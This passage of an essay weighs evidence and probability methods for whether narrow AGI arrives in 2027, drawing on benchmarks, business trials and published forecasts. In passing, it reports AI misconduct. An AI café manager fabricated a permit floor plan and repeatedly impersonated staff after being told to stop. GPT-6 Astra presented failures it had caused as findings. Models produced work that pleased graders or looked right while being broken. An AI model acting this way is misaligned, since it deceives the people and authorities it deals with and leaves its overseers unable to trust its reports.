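OpenAI has since built a second version with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than its predecessor did.

### Freelance projects with human judges

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) adds the problem of judging quality. It covers 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

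The researchers first tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. That makes the projects messy in an important way, because developers can't easily write a program to reward good work.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were crude. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and others submitted corrupt files or drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The best score then rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and to 15.8% with Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

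This is the best reply to the messy-work argument. If skill hardly spread beyond checkable tasks, AI should have stayed bad at work that only a person can judge. Instead, its success rate on such work rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. *A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". It also expressed doubt that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and admitted that if it did, the other predictions might fail too. AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and the Remote Labor Index results are direct evidence against the prediction about verification.

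Better equipment explains part of the rise. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI played a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The gains from these changes matter to anyone who wants the work done, so they count towards what AI can do, but they are weaker evidence that practice at coding makes a model better at design. Better equipment is a less likely explanation for the latest jump, because Fable 5.1, released only two months before Fable 5.2, scored 17.9%.

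### What a score of 41% leaves undone

A client would still reject nearly three in five of Fable 5.2's projects. In July, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, so the score may not climb as AI's time horizon grows. They could produce in minutes digital art that would take a professional hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game by playing it, both of which a professional can do quickly.

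We can also infer little about any one field from an average of 41%. If the index's 23 categories of work were all the same size, an AI could reach 41% by completing 90% of the projects in ten categories and about 4% in the other thirteen. It would then be close to a professional's standard for self-contained work in ten fields. It could also reach 41% by completing that share of the projects in every category, and then it wouldn't be close to that standard in any field.

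Later scores might also be slightly too high, because evaluators spent an average of only 11 minutes on each project. That is enough time to notice an empty file, but subtler faults take longer to find. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the malformed model. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as AI's work becomes more complex.

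The excluded projects are a bigger limitation. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in a team, such as project management. They also left out search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear. The remaining briefs contain everything the freelancer needed. The researchers accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work.

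The index therefore tests only one of the four difficulties. Fable 5.2's score is good evidence that AI can learn to do work whose quality is hard to judge, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to deal with incomplete instructions, other people and slow results.

### Requirements buried in the files

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes the instructions harder to find. It has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each several weeks long. The AI has to search nearly 2,000 files, some of which contradict each other. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. In each task, the AI also has to notice requirements that the request doesn't mention.

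Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led the field in June but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The strongest models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the prompt, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Scattered information made the work harder, but the models also failed nearly half the checks that required no searching, so better search alone wouldn't fix all the failures.

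By November, Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of the checks in a revised version of the test, only about five points more than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, even though it scored roughly twice as high as they did on the Remote Labor Index. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* also gives a combined rating that includes analysis and presentation, and on that rating Fable 5.2 was slightly behind Opus 5.5.

Performance jumped on freelance work but improved much less on office work. The most likely reason is that the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of 3D modelling, video and graphic design, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects. If so, the jump mostly reflects progress at design and is weaker evidence of progress on messy work in general.

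The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met 65% of the criteria that the group applies to its employees, but every finished product would still have needed revision or rejection. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models didn't meet the group's standard either.

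The group did drop one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Messy jobs may usually change this way, with AI taking over one task at a time while a person keeps the rest.

### Vending machines, charity drives and a café

Running a business involves slow feedback as well as incomplete instructions. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an AI starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000.

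Another tenfold increase would take AI past that figure, but the simulation is an imperfect guide to business. Its best strategy is to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing, then sell only items with very high margins. Some newer models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. The models rarely step back to work out how to maximise their profit, and this weakness seems the most likely to matter outside the simulation.

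AI Village gives models real-world projects that involve real people. By July 2026 its agents had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models forgot what they were doing, and people had to step in. The newer ones need less help but spend too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans. A student volunteer could probably match this record. Progress is hard to measure because the projects and the technical set-up changed so often.

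The company Andon Labs has gone furthest, by putting AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, an AI manager, runs the café. It hired two baristas, whom it manages through a chat app, and arranged the electricity and broadband. But it also ordered 120 eggs, which the kitchen can't cook, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. When it applied for an outdoor seating permit, it made up the floor plan. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

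In its first two months, the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop, which an AI called Luna manages, saw its funds fall from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna is fairly good at daily operations but does almost no long-term planning.

Two businesses are a very small sample, and most new cafés run by people fail too. A fairer comparison would give an inexperienced human manager the same premises and budget. The figures are also from July, before Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out. Still, the two businesses are the only tests here that combine incomplete instructions, other people and slow results with real money. Mona's worst mistakes also went beyond a beginner's bad luck. A human manager who twice impersonated a colleague to a licensing authority, as Mona did, would probably be fired.

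### Whether the gap is closing

AI is getting better at both clean and messy work. For the one-year question, it matters whether messy work is catching up, and Wiblin says no existing test can settle this. One can see why by comparing GDPval, the cleaner test, with the Remote Labor Index:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest success rate | over 95% (July 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
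| Growth in success rate | 2 times | 16.5 times |
| Gain in percentage points | over 47 | 39 |
| Fall in failure rate | over 90% | 40% |
| Growth in odds (successes per failure) | over 21 times | 27 times |

The messier work is catching up very fast when measured by growth in the success rate, but falling behind when measured by the drop in failures. An employer who wants to replace human staff should probably care more about failures, but no single measure is the correct one. The two tests also use different kinds of judges, and their latest scores are four months apart.

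If the odds on the Remote Labor Index grew 27-fold again over the next thirteen months, the score would reach about 95% around the end of 2027. This extrapolation is rough, and the trend partly reflects better equipment. It still shows that messy work isn't always many years away, though nobody has a comparable trend for running a café.

Whether messy work holds AI back depends partly on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Wiblin writes that outsiders still know almost nothing about this, although the AI companies may know more from their own experiments. If the improvement is large, more of the same training could be enough to produce a competent manager. If it is small, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager.

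The evidence from the newest models is mixed. Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. This is evidence that skill spreads to new tasks. But success at a task like unscrewing a bottle cap is easy to check, so the result is weaker evidence that skill will spread to messy work, where success is harder to check.

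GPT-6.2 Astra is less encouraging. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most feedback on the model has been negative. If he is right, a model can get better at hard problems without getting better at understanding requests.

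Instead of relying on skill to spread by itself, developers can have another AI grade messy work and use the grades as a reward, which makes the work roughly checkable. *A Bear Case* expected this to give at most a one-off improvement. A model may learn to produce work that the grader rates highly but that doesn't serve the client, and Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The method is also limited by how well the grader can judge the work. The Center for AI Safety's judge overrated new models partly because it couldn't use professional software well enough to inspect their work.

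### Learning on the job

Another explanation for AI's trouble with messy work is that it lacks continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A new employee gradually learns which customers complain and what the boss means by "soon", but most AI models stop learning when their training ends. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped create the Remote Labor Index, said in 2025 that agents "don't have long-term memory storage and can't do continual learning from experiences", according to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*.

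There is a good case that the ability to learn is essential. Programmers who know a project may be much faster than newcomers, and an AI that can't learn remains a newcomer. Giving it examples doesn't fully make up for this. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style, the model still produced a cluttered graphic, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Much of what employees know about their workplace also isn't written down, so a longer prompt can't supply it.

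But similar predictions have been wrong before. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Many in the industry thought agents couldn't do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance. Within two months, tens of thousands of programmers, including Karpathy, were praising agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, continual learning hadn't progressed at all. More data and computing power had made each step reliable enough for an agent to complete a long series of them.

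Coding agents succeeded without learning on the job, which is a strong reason to distrust claims that AI must wait for a particular missing ability. Their success is weaker evidence about messy jobs, because the work programmers could suddenly hand over was well specified. A good specification contains what an experienced colleague would already know. Learning on the job matters most when nobody has written that knowledge down, and the success of coding agents doesn't show that AI can do such work without it.

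Written notes might be a partial substitute. Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game *Slay the Spire* with files where it could save notes between sessions. The files improved its play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Stronger models may make better use of the same simple memory, without any new invention. Notes can easily record that a supplier delivers late, but it is less clear that they can pass on a skill such as judging when a customer is about to leave, which people seem to learn mainly through practice.

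The existing tests can't show how well notes work over months of employment. AA-Briefcase follows a project from week to week, but each task is a separate run in which the AI can't see its own earlier submissions. The Remote Labor Index uses unconnected projects.

How much this matters also depends on the field. A tax preparer who sees each client once a year can do most of the job from a well-kept file, and so could an AI. A café manager has to learn how much food sells on a wet Tuesday, which nobody can write into the instructions before the café opens.

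## How to put a probability on a single year

Nobody knows how long messy work will hold AI back, so a forecaster can only give a probability for 2027. But forecasters usually state their timing as a date or a number of years. "About five years away" is normally a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen within five years as after that. Turning that median into a probability for 2027 also requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years.

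### From a median to a yearly chance

The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year, as if someone rolled a die each January. If the yearly chance is *p*, the probability that nothing has happened after *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. When *T* is the median, that probability is one half, which gives

*p* = 1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

A median wait of five years therefore means a 13% chance of arrival in the first year, a median of two years means 29%, and a median of one year means 50%. Someone whose median estimate for narrow AGI in law is five years away should think it a little less likely to arrive in 2027 than a die is to land on six.

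For AI, the yearly chance probably isn't constant. It should rise if systems are getting steadily closer to a professional's level, and rise faster if AI speeds up the research. Suppose it builds up from zero in proportion to the time that has passed. The exponent in the formula then becomes −1/*T*², and a distant median implies a much smaller chance in the first year:

| Median wait | First-year chance if constant | First-year chance if rising from zero |
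|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 13% | 3% |
| 3 years | 21% | 7% |
| 2 years | 29% | 16% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |

Starting from zero exaggerates the effect, since some chance already exists today. Still, two people who both say "five years" could, without noticing, give probabilities for 2027 that differ by a factor of more than four. One way to reveal the difference is to ask how many years they will say next December if nothing has arrived. Someone who assumes a constant chance will still say five, while someone who assumes a rising chance will say about four.

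The yearly chance can also fall over time. A forecaster might think that today's methods will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. Brendan Halstead's August forecast for an Automated Coder follows this pattern, with a median of January 2029 but a 90% date of January 2050. With the same median and a constant yearly chance, the 90% date would be in 2034.

### One field or any field

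Suppose that five fields, say law, accounting, diagnosis, software and graphic design, each have a 15% chance of getting a narrow AGI in 2027. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the chance of at least one is 56%. If instead either all five happen or none do, the chance of at least one is only 15%. The average number of successes is 0.75 in both cases.

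Progress in different fields is probably partly correlated. Developers sell the same general models to lawyers and designers, so a much better model would help in every field, and a chip shortage would slow them all. But fields don't move in step. AI went from helping mathematicians to outdoing them at proofs while it still couldn't do a doctor's job, and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessors' scores on freelance projects while improving much less on office work.

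A simple model includes both effects. Suppose there is a 25% chance that 2027 is a fast year for AI, in which each field has a 45% chance, and that in an ordinary year each has a 5% chance. Each field's overall chance is still 15%. If the fields are independent within each kind of year, the chance of at least one success is 41%. (In principle it could even exceed 56%, if companies could only master one field by neglecting the others.)

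This is enough to make people misunderstand each other. One person says 15% and means law, while another says 41% and means any of the five, yet they may agree about every field. The gap grows as the list gets longer. With twenty independent fields at 15% each, the chance of at least one success is 96%, so anyone who waits until December to name the field will nearly always find one that succeeded.

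Real fields have unequal chances, so it matters less how closely they are linked. If software has a 40% chance and the other four have 15%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the chance of at least one success is between 40% and 59%. A forecaster also has to exclude fields that AI has already mastered. If proving theorems counts as a field, narrow AGI seems to have arrived in that field by October 2026, and only a claim about another field is still a forecast.

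### Promises that came too early

Self-driving cars are the standard warning against forecasts that a technology will arrive soon. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paying robotaxi passengers rode in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin with an employee on board. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so a forecast of "robotaxis in 2020" came true for one company in one place, even though Musk's forecast of a million Teslas failed.

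Self-driving cars could handle ordinary driving long before they could handle rare situations, and forecasters treated the rare situations as a small remaining task. Repeating the forecast each year was a separate mistake. If a 50% chance were correct every January, eight misses in a row would happen only once in 256 times. After a run like that, distrusting the method makes more sense than moving the date by another year.

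*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, was also too early, but by much less. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

The average combines overestimates and underestimates. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace in the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central version of their model.

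Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet anyone can check. Their grade for 2025 also may not apply to 2027. By November, the same group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### Making a vague forecast testable

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government policy recommendations that included a forecast of "powerful AI". A blog post about them said the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but the submission said only that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The first wording suggests a chance of at least 50%, while the second is compatible with perhaps 25%.

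Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025). Anthropic had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks. Greenblatt translated this into three abilities: doing virtually all AI research, doing virtually all the remote scientific work of a given company in most fields, and doing the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed counting the forecast as false if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

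Waiting until July 2027 would have meant a year and a half without feedback, so Greenblatt also worked backwards to earlier milestones. If powerful AI were to finish training in March 2027, he reasoned, AI should make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and do virtually all their work by December. He wrote that he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15% if the June milestones arrived on time.

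AI appears to have missed the later milestones. On this schedule, it should have been completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months in September. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only about 35% of internal research tasks of four to eight hours. METR also found that AI at Anthropic still mostly helped human researchers. Greenblatt's 6% therefore looks sound so far, although the deadline is seven months away. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that will be only weak evidence that 6% was a better forecast than 50%, because the 6% forecast gave that outcome a 94% chance, less than twice the chance the other gave it.

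Greenblatt was too cautious about the smaller steps. The trend he relied on implied that by the end of 2026 AI would manage 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached both levels by May. His schedule for Anthropic also had AI completing huge, easily checked software projects in October or November 2026, and something close to this happened by March. Redwood Research reports that he then nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. At a constant rate, the new estimate is about 12% a year.

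### Progress that overtook the forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has published one of the best records of single-year forecasts. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she scored her predictions for 2025. She had overestimated AI's performance on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated its revenue. She predicted that the leading AI companies' combined sales for December 2025, multiplied by twelve, would be about $17 billion. The actual figure was $30.5 billion, though the 2024 baseline she was given may have been too low.

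Planned Obsolescence (2026) first predicted that the longest 50% time horizon in 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that METR could no longer measure it properly. This was already above the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR
 put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Planned Obsolescence revised its guess for December to more than 100 hours.

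Cotra had also listed ten concrete achievements. She gave five of them about an 80% chance each by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked them in mid-August:

| Field | About 80% likely | Status in August | About 20% likely | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
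| Organising | plan a child's birthday party | unclear | plan a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | close | make a festival-quality short film | not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | make a passable visual novel | probably done | make an excellent one | not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | write a paper fit for a top journal | done in spirit |

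Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities were still quite accurate. She expected four successes in the first group and one in the second, and by August there were about three and one, with more than four months left. Her larger error was in predicting which fields would advance first. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, while organizing a wedding with a hundred guests and many suppliers was as far off as she had thought.

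She also points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Forecasts that people can score tend to be about checkable tasks, where AI improves fastest. A run of over-cautious forecasts about such tasks is therefore weak evidence that forecasts about whole professions are also over-cautious.

Misjudging the pace of progress matters a lot when the deadline is only a year away. At 65% of the expected pace, a system expected in twelve months takes about eighteen, and at one and a half times the expected pace, a system expected in eighteen months takes twelve. If errors of this size are normal, a forecaster can be fairly confident about whether a system will arrive by the end of 2027 only if they expect it before about September 2027 or after the middle of 2028.

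### What forecasters expect now

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, has long given a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his definition as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. A system would qualify if it passed tests of all those tasks and if teams with full access to its workings then spent months looking for weak points and found none. In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he has since raised it to 65%, amid November's run of scientific results.

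"By 2028" is ambiguous. If it means before 2028 begins, Legg is giving a 65% chance for roughly the next year. If it means by the end of 2028, a constant yearly chance would give about 41% for 2027.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI, which the company defines as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, could be two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that his estimate in December 2025 was five to ten years. If these ranges are treated as medians and the yearly chance as constant, his implied probability of AGI within the coming year rose from 7–13% to 21–29%. But he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

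Independent forecasters have changed their forecasts just as quickly. In February, a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report on Anthropic.

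Surveys of researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large survey from 2023. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. The survey is too old to help much with a forecast for 2027, but it shows how much the date can depend on the definition, even among the same respondents.

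| Forecaster | Made in | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | late 2026 | an agent that can do most people's typical cognitive tasks | 65% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | an AI that can take over AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
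| AI researchers surveyed | 2023 | machines better than humans at every task | median of 2047 |

### From AGI to narrow AGI

These forecasts are mostly about AGI and set only a minimum probability for narrow AGI, though people often read them as forecasts for both. An AI that can do all white-collar work at a professional's level can do legal research, so narrow AGI for legal research must be at least as likely by the same date. Someone who accepts a 35% chance of AGI before 2028 can't consistently give narrow AGI for legal research only a 20% chance.

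A low probability for AGI doesn't imply a low probability for narrow AGI. Someone can consistently give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and narrow AGI for software engineering a 60% chance, because AI might master software and remain poor at everything else. A forecast for AGI can therefore serve only as a lower limit on the probability of narrow AGI.

Legg's forecast isn't even a lower limit for most professions. Most people can't do competent legal research, so a system could pass all his tests without being able to do it either. His "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, would come much closer to providing a lower limit, but he expects it three to six years after the minimal version.

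A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten is more useful here. It gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Law might be in the other 10%, but the chance that AI could do a randomly chosen knowledge-work job by then would be at least 22.5%. The forecast covers only what AI could do, so a commenter combined it with the same forecaster's views on how fast AI spreads and got only a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030.

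### If companies slow down on purpose

Technical forecasts usually assume that companies go as fast as they can, but Anthropic has begun to hold back a little. On November 30, it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the second part of an argument that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began in September.

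Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company's pause in pretraining probably makes little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates it. Pretraining is only one source of progress, and the company's other research continues during the pause. If a system had a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, removing three days from the year would lower that to 49.7%.

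A waiting period before a company may use a new model to build better ones would matter more. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that the longer period, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. By the same arithmetic, a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 would fall to about 44%, and a 50% chance of the white-collar AI would fall to between 33% and 39%. If the monthly chance rises during the year, the reduction is larger, because the delay pushes the most likely months into 2028.

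Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A delay at one company also has less effect on whether any company builds a narrow AGI in 2027 than on whether that company does, because a competitor might build one first.

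Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better filters against misuse. Delays like this could easily determine whether customers can buy a system before the end of 2027, though not whether one exists.

A forecaster who wants a single number has to include the chance of a much bigger slowdown. Suppose narrow AGI for some field has a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies carry on as now, and a 10% chance if governments or the companies themselves impose a long pause. If a pause is 20% likely, the overall chance is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. Lifland and colleagues publish only the first kind of probability, which assumes companies carry on as now. Their forecast for 2027 can't be tested if the pause they are campaigning for happens.

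## What would count as evidence

Forecasters should update their probability for 2027 as the year goes on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a narrow AGI for tax work will exist by the end of December, and in March a company announces that its agent has passed a professional exam for accountants. The size of the update should depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the announcement if such an AGI will exist by the end of December, divided by the probability of the announcement if it won't.

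### How far one observation should move a forecast

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If an observation is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the odds of the claim from 0.25 to 1, or from a 20% chance to a 50% chance. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, it raises the odds to 0.3, or a 23% chance.

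| Likelihood ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |

An AI that could do a tax preparer's whole job would very probably pass the exam, say 95% of the time. But if an AI that couldn't do the job would also pass 80% of the time, the ratio of the two is about 1.2, and a pass should hardly change the forecast. People tend to find a pass impressive because they consider only the first probability.

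Missing evidence also counts, but only if one would have expected to see it. Suppose an observation has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it's false. If it doesn't appear, a forecast that started at 20% should fall to 6%. If the two chances are instead 8% and 2%, the observation is still four times as likely if the claim is true, but its absence lowers the forecast only to 19%.

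Several weak observations can add up. Four independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability of 20% to 34%. Ten articles about the same test score aren't independent, so they should count as one observation.

Nobody can measure most of these ratios, so the ones below are judgements. Even a rough guess at the denominator is useful, because it makes a forecaster think about how the same news could appear if the claim were false.

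### Announcements that AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said that, for him personally, "we're there".

Huang had made such an announcement before. R&D World reported earlier in the year that he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. Brockman estimated at the time that he was "70 to 80% there". Someone who has declared AGI once under such a modest definition will probably do so again after the next impressive release, whatever that model can do.

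Both men also have a commercial interest in making such statements. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned in 2025 that AI companies would have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system AGI, since part of their valuation may depend on the promise of AGI. If the chance of executives making such statements were 90% in a world with AGI and 75% in a world without it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2.

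The AGI Society looked for evidence beyond the announcements by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game onwards. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line. Nobody had run some of the proposed tests on Astra, and the comparison for the imitation game relied on earlier GPT models. In one test on the list, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. They fixed that standard in advance, which neither announcement did.

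The comparison also exposed the common mistake of assuming that a company with impressive results in five fields has one system that could produce them all. A stronger internal model found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. It was easy to credit Astra with the proof because OpenAI revealed it within days of the announcements.

An announcement is stronger evidence if it names a field and a test, or if it goes against the speaker's interest. In November, OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development". A company that sells AI agents gains few customers by saying that, so the statement should lower a forecast of narrow AGI in AI research by more than Brockman's remark raised it. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may also have played down its progress to reassure regulators.

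### One score on one test

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to bear more directly on AGI than any of its other results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's own system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

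| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Other models show similar effects. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

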